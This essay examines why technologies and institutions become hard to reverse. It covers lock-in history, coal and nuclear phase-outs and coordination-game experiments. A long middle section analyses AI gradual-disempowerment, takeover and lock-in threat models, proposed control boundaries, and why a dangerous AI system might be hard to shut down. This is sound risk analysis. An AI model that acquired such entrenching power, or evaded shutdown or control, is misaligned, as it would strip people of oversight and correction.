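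A town could test whether it can still fall back on cash by going without card payments for a day. But it would be hard to tell from one day how difficult giving up cards permanently would be. The change could look too easy because customers can put off large purchases for a day, or too hard because nobody has had time to adapt.

### Momentum, standards and irreversible networks

The historian Thomas Hughes described how electric power networks acquired *technological momentum* as they grew. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) quotes his account. Manufacturers first invested in factories to make the equipment. Colleges then taught the new technology, and research institutions worked on its main problems. Throughout, engineers, skilled workers and managers invested their experience in the system.

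This adds people's careers to Collingridge's account. A society could replace every machine in a power network and still face thousands of engineers whose skills had lost their value. The existing network depends on those engineers to work, and they also have an interest in keeping it.

Momentum does not protect a particular design from a rival. Thomas Edison opened his first electric system in New York in 1882, using direct current, which he could transmit less than 2 km. Transformers let alternating current travel much further. The two systems competed intensely from 1887 to 1892, and alternating current won and eventually absorbed the direct-current network. This was substitution, since people still depended on electricity and the winning design led them to rely on larger, more centralised power stations.

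The French sociologist Michel Callon studied the *techno-economic network*, a combination of people, machines, documents and money that gives each participant a role. He used "translation" for the process by which some participants define the roles of others, as when a card company's contract turns a shopkeeper into a "merchant" with certain duties. Callon proposed two criteria for judging how irreversible a network has become. A translation is more irreversible the harder it is to return to a time when it was only one possibility among several, and the more it shapes later translations.

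For the card network, the first criterion is whether cash is still a practical alternative, and the second is whether new services, such as online tax records, assume that people pay by card. An arrangement can meet one criterion without meeting the other. For example, a city may have permanently lost its horse-drawn trams and still be free to choose between buses and trains.

Callon developed this idea in a chapter of *A Sociology of Monsters*, which Law (1991) edited. He argued that standards, from the shape of a plug to the number of customers a salesman must contact each month, make a network harder to reverse. Anyone who wants to create new links must first undo the existing ones by recruiting new allies. This resembles a coordination barrier, but Callon also explains why the allies are hard to recruit. The standards already define what each of them does and how they measure success.

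He also noticed that the cost of changing a network becomes easier to calculate as the network stabilizes and everyone's role becomes fixed. But the calculation covers only the existing network. An estimate of the cost of giving up cards might therefore be precise about lost sales but include almost nothing about the payment methods people would invent if cards disappeared.

Callon's brief illustrations, such as the microcomputer industry, clarify his terms, but they can't show how often networks become irreversible or how long they stay that way. He did not think irreversibility was permanent. He says it can fall catastrophically when markets collapse or whole industries break apart.

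### Carbon lock-in

Unruh combined many of these ideas to explain why industrial economies still relied on fossil fuels. Under *carbon lock-in*, technologies and institutions grow together and sustain each other. He calls the combination a "techno-institutional complex", which includes power stations and cars as well as the companies, professional bodies, laws and government agencies that have developed around them.

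His main historical example is the American car. In 1885 the petrol engine seemed less promising than steam or electricity because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. But it benefited from lucky events and from cheap petrol, then a by-product of kerosene production. In the 1890s about 1,900 American firms were building petrol vehicles. By the 1920s only a few dozen remained, and by 1955 three companies had 90% of the domestic market.

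Institutions grew up at the same time. The YMCA helped set up technical schools for mechanics, and universities created departments of highway engineering. Cement makers, rubber companies, brick manufacturers and motorists' clubs all lobbied the government to build roads. New roads made cars more useful, so more people drove and the lobby gained members.

Finance also helped entrench existing technology. Unruh reports that American companies funded nearly 90% of their investment between 1952 and 1995 from their own cash flow. Successful companies mostly spent this money on improving what they already made, while newcomers with a different technology had to find money elsewhere on harder terms.

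In Arthur's simple model of competing technologies, a rival needs a better offer for the next buyer, but in Unruh's account it may also need new training courses, safety rules, lenders and political supporters. The existing ones make each other hard to change, as the courts and the power companies did in the earlier example. Seto, Davis and colleagues add in *Carbon Lock-In* that energy systems are especially prone to entrenchment because they are expensive to build and last a long time.

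It is harder to show how much lock-in contributes to the delay. Unruh points to energy savings that people had apparently overlooked. A 1980 British government study found cost-effective ways to cut the country's energy intensity by 20%. After the country had made those savings, a 1990 study found another 20%. Lock-in could explain why such opportunities remain, but so could hidden costs, ordinary ignorance or advances in technology between the two studies. Unruh accepts that systematic research had not settled whether the savings were as cheap as they looked.

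He also repeats the disputed stories about QWERTY and VHS, but his argument does not depend on them, because even a good choice can become hard to abandon.

Unruh describes carbon lock-in as persistent but not permanent, and argues that escaping it may require forces from outside the system (Unruh, 2002). Other researchers have since applied the term well beyond energy. In *Unlocking lock-in and path dependency*, Goldstein et al. (2022) apply it to problems such as poverty traps, and argue that the usual focus on large technologies and institutions misses what happens on a smaller scale. A wider definition makes it easier to notice how lock-in affects a poor household, but also makes it more important to say what would have to change, because a household in debt and a national grid need different kinds of help.

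### How this differs from an accident

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. The accidents he described usually involve component failures, but these are often small and become dangerous when they combine, so on his account a system can cause harm without an obvious breakdown.

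The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that accidents can happen even when every component does exactly what its designers specified. A likely example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought that its sensors had picked up a jolt when the legs unfolded, and that its software, which was designed to shut down the engines after landing, had registered this as a landing and shut them down while the craft was still in the air.

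| | Does a component have to fail? | When does the loss occur? | What could reduce the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal accident** | Usually several do, in small ways | During the accident | Simpler systems with more time to respond |
| **Component-interaction accident** | No | During the accident | Better rules for how the parts work together |
| **Systemic irreversibility** | No | Mainly when someone tries to leave | A working fallback and a coordinated departure |

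Systemic irreversibility is a condition that can last for decades without an accident. Users may still pay for it in the meantime, for example if a supplier raises prices because it knows they can't leave. An accident can reveal the condition, as when a blackout shows people what life without electricity is like.

A technology's good safety record does not mean it would be easy to remove. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that civil aviation and nuclear power have managed their risks well, partly through multiple layers of protection and standardised procedures. It puts projected radiation deaths at zero for Three Mile Island and close to zero for Fukushima, although the Fukushima evacuation caused about 50 deaths. Chernobyl was much worse, with about 35 early deaths and a projected 4,000 from cancer. Even if this favourable judgement is right, it doesn't show whether a country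 could close its reactors, and a good safety record may encourage people to rely on them more.

### "Cannot" or "will not"?

Many critics would say that these accounts understate how often "nobody can remove this arrangement" means that those with the power to remove it don't want to. Collingridge's dilemma can be read either way. Croy emphasises the other technologies that would have to change, while *Social Control of Technological Risks* emphasises the groups that have an interest in keeping the technology. Pearson (2016) notes that legally binding rules can become hard to change and let established companies protect their interests.

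The history of leaded petrol supports the critics. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s the limit for safe exposure to lead was based on the findings of one leading expert, Kehoe, and turned out to be wrong. In Britain, industrial pressure strongly influenced government policy, which officials justified by citing scientific uncertainty. A national campaign against leaded petrol began in 1981, and polls showed that 90% of the public supported removing the lead, but general sales continued until the end of 1999. Some older engines needed lead to protect their valves, but this dependence alone can hardly explain the earlier resistance to removing it. Drivers also kept their cars throughout, so this is a case of changing a component.

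One way to separate owners' interests from users' dependence is to imagine that a government fully compensates the owners for closing an arrangement tomorrow. If users could manage well without it, the owners' interests were the main obstacle to closing it. If hospitals would lose power, an obstacle remains despite the compensation, because users still depend on the arrangement.

Whether an arrangement can be undone can change over time, as it did with coal power in Britain. In 2012 coal supplied about two-fifths of the country's electricity. If the government had bought every coal-fired power station and closed them all that winter, the country would have faced severe shortages. But gas, wind and other sources replaced much of coal's output, and from 2013 a carbon tax made coal more expensive to burn. In 2015 the government announced that it intended to end coal power within ten years. The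 last station closed in September 2024 without a blackout.

The government therefore could not remove coal power within one year, but could within twelve. The long delay also gave interested parties time to object, and a more determined government might have finished sooner. A power station's age is a poor guide to how long it will stay open, because higher running costs, such as those imposed by the tax, can make an owner close it before it wears out. However, Britain only substituted other sources for coal, and still relied on gas and the same electricity grid.

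Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors in April 2023 although they still worked, which shows how much political will can achieve when other power stations can fill the gap. Dependence on the reactors still delayed the closure. The government had planned it for the end of 2022 but postponed it because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Germany found coal harder to give up. It added a great deal of renewable power without replacing the older energy sources. Its 2020 coal law promised €4.35 billion to companies that burned lignite, a type of coal, and allowed the last coal-fired power stations to run until 2038. The payments were a response to the owners' interests. The reason for the long deadline is less clear, since it gave the country time to build alternatives but also protected jobs in mining regions.

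The objection from political will is strongest when a good fallback already exists, because users would lose little from a closure. It is weaker when no fallback exists, but critics can still ask why nobody built one. An energy company that lobbies against wind farms today may be able to say truthfully in ten years that the country can't manage without its coal, but the company's resistance to change will have helped cause that dependence.

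## The argument about artificial intelligence and the long-term future

Britain could carry out a planned phase-out of coal because its voters, officials and engineers still had the influence, money and skills to replace it. Some researchers worry that people could gradually lose those means, and with them the ability to change course, as companies and governments hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do it well.

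Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out this argument in detail. By disempowerment they mean that people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Most discussion of extreme risks from AI concerns people who misuse it or AI systems that suddenly seize power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss, which could happen even if every AI system did what its operators asked. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

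1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part in them.
2. AI can replace people in most of the roles they play there.
3. Competition penalises companies and countries that refuse to make the replacement.
4. When people lose influence over one of these systems, they become less able to correct the others.
5. The loss of human influence would therefore be effectively irreversible.

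The first two premises explain why people might lose influence. The conclusion that they could not get it back depends on the third and fourth premises, and on an assumption that people won't use their remaining influence in time. Kulveit and colleagues believe it is still possible to intervene, so they are describing what could happen if nobody does enough.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

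Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay, and because the customer has usually earned the money by working. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. On their account, the economy provides what people want largely because it depends on their work and spending. Governments likewise need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

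People also steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that an institution's need for people may matter even more than these controls. This need is also harder to notice, because institutions have always had it.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) argues that the owners of capital have always needed other people's labour and skills. If AI and robots could supply a country's production and military power, these elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and none to support a universal basic income for displaced workers. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome.

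The best available evidence for the first premise comes from *rentier states*, whose governments rely on income from oil or similar sources rather than on taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that such governments become more independent of their citizens. But oil wealth has other effects, such as attracting corruption and foreign interference, so it is hard to tell how much the lack of taxes contributes to that independence. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it became a major oil exporter, and it has remained a democracy. This suggests that the order of events matters, but it doesn't refute the premise, because Norway still taxes its citizens heavily.

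Pensioners are harder to reconcile with the premise. Most do little paid work and no military service, yet many governments spend large sums on them. They can vote, and younger workers expect to retire, so deliberate controls seem able to protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that workers still pay for the pensions, and that these controls are untested in a country where almost nobody's labour is needed. A better test would look for places where the state came to need its citizens less but their voting rights stayed the same, and check whether public services and civil liberties got worse.

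### How completely would AI replace people?

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people did the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could increasingly do both, so displaced workers might not find more sophisticated work to move into.

The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues requires AI to replace people very broadly. Even if the electricians who maintained its data centres were the only people an AI-run economy still needed, they could halt it by going on strike. Widespread AI use is therefore not enough to show such broad replacement, since an accountant who uses AI every day is still doing a job. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised.

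The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect any such change to be slow. They argue in their guide to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will arrive gradually even if its capabilities advance rapidly, because developers have to turn a capability into a useful product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws may have to change. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the stages with software: a language model is a capability, an AI code editor is a product, early adopters use AI to make simple apps, and extreme personalisation might come once everyone else has adapted.

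An online reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that a gradual arrival would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, so it could also happen if adoption is slow. Slow adoption helps mainly by giving people more time to notice what is happening and respond.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples also supports the other side. They point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it. This shows that institutions can be slow to adopt something new, but also that people can get stuck with an arrangement they know is costing them a great deal. If an institution takes 30 years to adopt AI because its rules, contracts and training are so hard to change, it may need just as long to change them back.

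Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI systems without *alignment*, which means getting a system to pursue what people want, and that such control doesn't seem particularly hard. Many safety researchers would dispute this, but gradual disempowerment does not depend on who is right. An AI system that helps a company replace its staff and lobby against regulation may be completely under the company's control, but the staff and the public still lose influence. Carvalho makes this point when he asks who will control the people who control AI.

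### The cost of abstaining

Suppose ten insurance companies each pay staff £10 to assess a claim, and AI could do it equally well for £4. An insurer that keeps its staff must charge more or earn less than rivals that switch to AI. All ten managers might prefer to keep people in charge, but each has a reason to switch before the others. Kulveit and colleagues think this pressure will extend from routine tasks to investment and other major decisions. They add that employers must pay taxes and meet safety standards for human workers but face few equivalent costs for AI.

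A law could require every insurer to have a person assess each claim. This would remove the disadvantage of keeping staff, but each insurer could still save £6 by evading the law, perhaps by hiring people to approve the AI's decisions without reading them. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of evasion to increase with the amount of money at stake. They therefore consider limits on AI influence mostly stopgaps, though perhaps important ones.

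This premise assumes that human involvement costs more than it is worth. If the AI system made mistakes that cost an average of £8 a claim, the insurer that kept its staff would have the advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that AI's benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys it, which gives companies and governments many opportunities to intervene. Regulators already prevent airlines from competing by hiring unlicensed pilots. To support the premise, we would need evidence that firms with real human control lose business to otherwise similar firms without it, and that regulators can't prevent this.

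Competition between countries is harder to regulate, because no government has authority over all of them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if one country gives up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up as those with the least powerful populations. But rivalry can be a reason to limit dependence on AI. A government that buys its AI from a foreign company has good reason to maintain a fallback in case the supply stops.

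Fallbacks may decay before AI has replaced anyone. If students expect AI to be able to do a translator's job in five years, fewer will train as translators. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment" and observe that it makes the expected change more likely. Carvalho adds that the remaining students will have fewer successful people to learn from. As in the earlier three-sector example, countries might at first face a coordination barrier that a treaty could overcome, but later have too few skilled people for a treaty to help.

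### When one system can no longer correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can damage each other as easily as they can keep each other in check. If AI makes companies too powerful, voters can elect a government that taxes them, but the companies can use their profits to influence elections and public opinion.

They also argue that a solution in one area can create a problem in another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. The citizens would be able to buy food, but they would depend on the government for their money, and the government would no longer depend on them for its taxes. They would have less to bargain with if it later restricted their rights, so it would matter more that the government stayed benevolent.

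Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence governments and culture. But many governments eventually restricted smoking and taxed it heavily, and smoking has declined sharply in countries such as Britain and the United States. So the example supports the claim that wealth can delay correction for a long time, but not that wealth can prevent it permanently. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that tobacco companies never replaced the voters, doctors and officials who opposed them.

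Losses of human influence in one area could cause losses in another without people losing everything. If people started with 100 points of influence, and a loss of 10 in the economy caused a loss of 5 in politics, which caused a loss of 2.5 in culture, and so on, the total loss would approach 20 points, leaving them with about 80. If each loss were 80% as large as the one before, they would keep about 50, and at 90% they would end up with almost nothing. If each loss were at least as large as the one before, they would eventually lose everything, however much they started with. "Mutual reinforcement" can describe any of these cases, so the conclusion depends on how strong the effect is, and no one has measured it for AI. Researchers could start by checking whether industries that gained economic power from earlier technologies then weakened the rules that applied to them, and by how much.

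### Would the loss be irreversible?

Gradual disempowerment involves two changes in who depends on whom. People come to depend on AI for goods and services, which makes it hard for them to stop using it. The institutions that provide those goods and services also stop depending on people, who then lose their bargaining power, because a boycott can't hurt a company that sells mainly to other AI-run companies. This resembles Winner's distinction between dependence and interdependence, except that here even the people nominally in charge, such as ministers and chief executives, could lose control.

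Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome from an extreme one. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain wealthy, perhaps richer than ever, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy and government. In *absolute disempowerment*, they might be unable to afford food or land because AI-run businesses can outbid them, or unable to protest because AI-run police can stop them.

The dependence test gives different results for these outcomes. If people in the milder case could live comfortably without AI, they could probably still vote to shut down much of it, so the obstacle would be systemic. In the extreme case, they might be unable to shut it down even if nobody needed it, because the police would prevent them. Neither a fallback nor an agreement among users would remove that obstacle. The paper's phrase "effectively irreversible" therefore covers two claims that need different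 evidence, one about how much people rely on AI and the other about who could overpower whom.

When people hand over decisions to AI, their loss of influence is not necessarily permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They define disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. They insist that each step towards such an outcome needs its own argument, since evidence that people are delegating more decisions doesn't show that they can't take them back.

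People might also regain influence without giving up AI. Regulators made cars much cleaner while cities continued to depend on them, and a government might similarly require an AI-run tax office to publish its reasoning and let citizens appeal to a human judge. So even if society can't live without AI, it may still be able to change how AI is used. Kulveit and colleagues would need to show that such reforms would also fail, which again depends on their claims about competition and mutual reinforcement.

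A testable version of the conclusion is that no large country could return its tax office to human decision-making within ten years for less than 1% of GDP a year.

Even with a claim this specific, an observer could struggle to tell whether people were trapped or content. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to influence culture, including what people want. If it leads people to stop caring about their own influence, perhaps nobody will try to regain it. The usual evidence that people are trapped, that somebody has tried to leave, would then be missing.

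### Other accounts of how AI could cause lasting harm

Several other accounts describe AI risks that build up slowly, but they differ on whether something has to go wrong. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* hypothesis, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, is that AI gradually weakens economic and political structures until a "triggering event" causes an irreversible collapse. For example, a society might cope with years of growing distrust and cyberattacks, then fail to recover from a financial crisis it would once have survived. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, there might never be a visible collapse.

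In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) explores the possibility that AI will cause a polycrisis, a set of harms that make each other worse. Bales divides the model into three claims: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and that the result will be a catastrophe. For example, a disinformation campaign might do 2 units of damage and a cyberattack on hospitals 3, but if the disinformation also stopped people from believing emergency instructions, the two together might do 12.

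Bales assumes that power will remain spread among many people and institutions, that change will be slow enough for people to engage with, and that no AI agent will have insatiable goals. He claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve attention, not that it is inevitable. Some of the harms he considers involve failures, such as an accident with a self-driving car. Others involve AI that works as intended but is misused by criminals or used by many employers to automate jobs at once. His model can therefore include systemic irreversibility but doesn't require it, since interacting harms might kill millions of people without leaving the survivors dependent on AI.

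*Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a 2026 conference paper by Kim, Lee and colleagues, focuses on dependence itself. They use "AI lock-in" for a process in which excessive reliance on AI causes people to lose skills and become less able to function independently. They say this is already emerging among individuals, societies and nations, and that an interruption of AI services or a geopolitical conflict could make its effects much worse. Of the accounts discussed here, this is the closest to fallback decay. It is also the easiest to test, because researchers can take AI away from people for a day and measure how well they work without it.

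That is narrower than the economist's usual meaning of lock-in. In Arthur's model, buyers are stuck because a technology's popularity makes it more attractive, even if they could still operate the alternative. Retraining would help a programmer who has forgotten how to write code without AI, but not one who remembers how but whose employer won't wait.

People might not unplug a dangerous AI system if they depend on it, despite the common reassurance that they always could. A system might also be hard to shut down because it acts too quickly, runs in too many places or hides what it is doing, but these would be obstacles even if nobody used it. Dependence gives everyone who would lose a service, a job or a companion a reason to oppose the shutdown. The less certain the danger is, the more easily they can argue that the certain loss matters more. This makes Collingridge's dilemma particularly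 awkward, because a system may acquire these defenders before anybody learns that it is dangerous.

| Account | Does something have to go wrong first? | What prevents a return? |
|---|---|---|
| **Kulveit and colleagues** | No | People have lost their economic and political influence |
| **Kasirzadeh** | Yes, a triggering event | Society is too weak to recover from the collapse |
| **Bales** | Not always: harms can come from accidents, misuse or normal use | The combined harms have destroyed humanity's long-term potential |
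| **Kim and colleagues** | Not for dependence to grow, but disruptions could greatly increase the harm | People have lost the skills they would need |
| **The unplugging argument** | No | Users would suffer from a shutdown and so resist it |

Bales defines an existential catastrophe partly by the impossibility of recovering from it. This definition determines what would count as an example, but only the particular harms can explain why people would be unable to recover.

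### Irreversible power in a single place

A different approach is to look for individual decisions that nobody can take back. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) argue that AI safety should mean preventing any "node", such as a person, an institution or an AI system, from releasing irreversible power on its own. They compare this to nuclear command systems, which don't let one person or faulty component launch a missile.

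Shu and Wei measure how much a node decides by multiplying the rate at which it makes decisions, the average impact of each decision, and the number of places where the decisions take effect. They then multiply the result by the share of decisions that the node can carry out without anyone effectively reversing them, which gives the node's *control mass*. The node with the greatest control mass really governs the system.

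They expect control to concentrate for much the same reason as in Arthur's model. Organisations send work to the node that performs it best for the price, and each task makes that node fit better with everything around it. A small risk of disaster per decision can then become a large overall risk. If an AI system makes a million independent decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss is about 63%.

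Their remedy has three boundaries:

- AI must have no authority to make decisions that would be very costly to reverse, such as using lethal force.
- AI must have no direct control over critical resources, such as weapons or energy supplies.
- AI must not expand its own powers beyond a small fixed rate unless somebody outside the system approves.

Shu and Wei present a theorem that these boundaries will keep the greatest control mass with humans, even if nobody can prove that the AI always behaves correctly. But an AI system can stay within the boundaries and still have more control mass than a person. Suppose a hospital's AI system changes 1,000 appointments a day, each with an impact of 1, and nobody reviews them. The hospital's director makes one decision a day with an impact of 500. The AI system then has twice the director's control mass, even though a receptionist could reverse any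 single change. The proof deals with this by counting only areas that matter for sovereignty, but the boundaries already require human approval in those areas, so the theorem mostly restates its assumptions.

The boundaries could still prevent some terrible accidents and abuses. They are much less useful against dependence, which can grow out of decisions that are each easy to reverse. After ten years, the hospital might have nobody left who knew how to run its appointments by hand, even though the system had never made an irreversible decision. Shu and Wei recognise that organisations face constant pressure to save time and money by weakening human review. A hospital director who must approve every important decision but can't run the hospital without the AI system may have little choice but to approve.

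Kulveit and colleagues' argument also implies that spreading power among many AI systems would not be enough. Ten thousand small systems run by different companies could replace most human workers even if none were especially powerful. Dividing control would remove the single point of failure but might make an organised withdrawal harder, because there would be no single owner to persuade or regulate.

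### How long could it last?

Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* discusses the idea that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. The post names this idea as one of the weakest parts of the blog's own argument for why the present century matters so much. It calls the blog's main discussion of the idea, in an essay on digital people, "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

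Riedel later developed the idea with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years or longer. Human institutions change as their members die, forget or disagree. An AI-run institution could store an exact record of its goals, make many copies, and use error correction to prevent the goals from drifting.

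An institution like this would be stable because of its design and its power to defeat challengers, so it might survive long after every user had found an alternative. A payment network that lasted only because people relied on it could become obsolete within a decade if a better way to pay appeared.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes two conditions that would help power last. One is *technological maturity*, a hypothetical point at which people or AI systems have invented every major technology, so no new invention can upset the existing order. The other is lasting *defence-dominance*, in which defenders can always hold what they have against attackers, perhaps because they live around widely separated stars. Both conditions are speculative. Technological maturity would also help dependence last, since nobody would be inventing new substitutes.

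Even a small yearly risk becomes serious over centuries. An arrangement with a 0.5% chance of ending each year has less than a 1% chance of surviving for 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a yearly risk of only about 0.07%. But if the risk started at 0.5% a year and halved every century, the arrangement would have about a 37% chance of lasting forever. Anyone arguing for permanence therefore has to explain why the risk would keep falling, as Forethought tries to do with its conditions, and not just show that the arrangement would be hard to leave today.

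Dependence on AI could last for centuries only if several things remained true. There would have to be no substitute that could do the same work without AI, or people would have to be unable to switch to one. Relearning the old skills would have to take each new generation too much effort or money, although books and recordings could preserve many of those skills. Someone or something would also have to keep making the chips and generating the electricity, because the dependence would end if the service did. A war that destroyed the chip factories might end the dependence, but it would also do terrible harm.

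History suggests that power within an arrangement can shift even when the arrangement continues. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the advantages. They use it to show that people who own capital might still lose out to AI. But the example also suggests that whoever gains power from AI could later lose it if growth keeps creating new rivals.

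Farming shows that people can depend on an arrangement for thousands of years and still change who controls it. People have farmed for about 10,000 years, and the world's eight billion people could not return to hunting and gathering, because wild food would support only a small fraction of them. In that time, people have replaced nearly all their tools and many of their crops, and farmers and governments have repeatedly changed who owns the land and who gets the harvest. People could likewise depend on AI for thousands of years and still change who controls it, unless the people or systems in control were able to stop them.

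## Laboratory experiments and simulations

Many reasons kept people from going back in the histories of farming, cars and coal, and nobody can rerun those histories with one reason removed. Experiments and simulations can isolate a single obstacle. In these studies, groups coordinate easily under some conditions and hardly at all under others, so it matters which conditions a real arrangement resembles.

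### When the lowest contributor sets everyone's pay

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil studied a coordination barrier in which one reluctant person can spoil the result for everybody. Crawford describes the design in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991). Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates each chose a number from 1 to 7, representing effort, without talking to each other. Each received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. If everyone chose 7, everyone earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, everyone earned $0.70. Somebody who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned $0.10.

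The students all did best if everyone chose 7, and in that case nobody had a reason to choose another number. But their first choices varied widely, and within ten rounds 72% of them had moved to 1. The lowest choice in the tenth round was 1 in all seven sessions.

Suppose anyone who doesn't choose 7 will choose 1. Choosing 7 then beats choosing 1 only if there is at least an even chance that everybody else will choose 7. In a group of 15, if each of the other 14 players is 95% likely to choose 7, the chance that all of them do is about 49%. A sensible player should therefore choose 1, even though almost everybody is expected to choose 7.

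Pairs did much better. When two students played together repeatedly, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds. There was no clear trend when partners changed every round, so both a small group and a lasting relationship seem to help. Di Girolamo (2015) compared groups of three and six and also found that the smaller ones coordinated more easily.

Van Huyck and colleagues also made high effort free for a few rounds. By the fifth of these rounds, 96% of the students were choosing 7. When the cost returned, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds, although they had just seen that the whole group could cooperate.

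History mattered much more in another version, where pay depended on the group's median choice and on how close each person was to it. Groups of nine almost always settled on the median from their first round. Members of a group that began at 4 would therefore earn $1.00 each, although they could have earned $1.30 each if all nine had chosen 7. Anyone who moved to 7 alone would have earned $0.55. This is a small-scale example of lock-in by historical accident, and it happened within ten rounds.

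Real arrangements can be compared with the two versions of the game by how many people it takes to spoil an attempt to leave them. One shop that keeps its card terminal does not stop the others from going back to cash, so giving up cards is closer to the median game. Changing which side of the road people drive on is closer to the weakest-link game, because a single driver on the old side can cause a crash.

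### Can higher rewards free a trapped group?

Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, first led groups into a bad outcome and then tried to get them out. Each group was a "firm" of four students, who each chose how many of their 40 weekly hours to spend working hard. The firm's bonus depended on the fewest hours any member chose. Their 2004 working paper gives results for 58 firms at universities in Barcelona and Cleveland. Each firm played 30 rounds.

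The bonus started at 6 units for each hour of effort by the person in the firm who put in the least, while each hour of a person's own effort cost them 5 units. If all four people put in 40 hours, each would earn 240 units, compared with 200 if nobody put in any. Someone who put in 40 hours while a colleague put in none would earn zero. By the tenth round, at least one person was putting in no effort in 45 of the 58 firms.

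Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus in most firms to 8, 10 or 14. Of the 38 firms that had been stuck at zero and got a higher bonus, 15 had all four members working the full 40 hours by round 20, but 11 were still at zero. Firms whose bonus stayed at 6 did not improve, so the pause and announcement alone were not enough.

Larger rises in the bonus worked no better than smaller ones. Among the stuck firms, 7 of the 24 that received a bonus of 14 reached full effort, compared with 8 of the 14 that received 8 or 10. Even at 8, an extra ten hours was worth the risk only if a student thought each of the other three was about 85% likely to do the same. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the rise worked mainly by signalling to everyone when to try again.

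This is encouraging for anyone trying to organise a departure. In the earlier three-sector example, a subsidy had to cover the first leaver's whole loss. In a small group with a common signal, some people may move first for less. Somebody still had to move first, though, and firms did best when several members responded at once with a large increase in effort. The students could also see everyone's effort after each round, and far fewer firms recovered in related experiments where participants saw only the lowest effort.

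Temporary rewards sometimes had lasting effects. Brandts and Cooper cut the bonus from 14 back to 6 in ten firms, eight of which had risen above zero effort. Two of the eight stayed at full effort throughout. In the other six, at least one person immediately cut back, after which two firms recovered and four settled at a lower level. A firm was more likely to recover if the remaining members maintained their effort for a few rounds, because when others cut back in response, more members followed.

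Waiting ten more rounds before raising the bonus made recovery slightly harder. The students were just as willing to try, but gave up sooner if their colleagues did not follow. This evidence is weak and concerns pessimism, not fallback decay. The students could work 40 hours as easily in round 30 as in round 1, whereas a country may never get its retired technicians back.

In *It's What You Say Not What You Pay* (2005), Brandts and Cooper let managers send messages as well as change bonuses, and found that messages were more effective at getting a firm out of the trap. The best messages asked for a specific, high level of effort and pointed out that everyone would benefit. Real industries have trade associations, regulators and newspapers through which people can communicate, so a coordination barrier that persists there needs more explanation than one in a laboratory where participants cannot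 communicate.

### The search for an inferior standard

The students in these firms had no rival product to choose. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, tested whether a worse product could keep its users simply by arriving first. In each market, four people chose between two platforms. They were of two types, like two buyers and two sellers, who want to be where the other type is but prefer to avoid competition from their own. In some markets, everyone had to use the inferior platform for the first third of the game and could then choose freely.

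Hossain and Morgan ran this contest 60 times. Every market ended up on a single platform, never the inferior one. A follow-up, *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011), also found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality, even where theory allowed both to survive.

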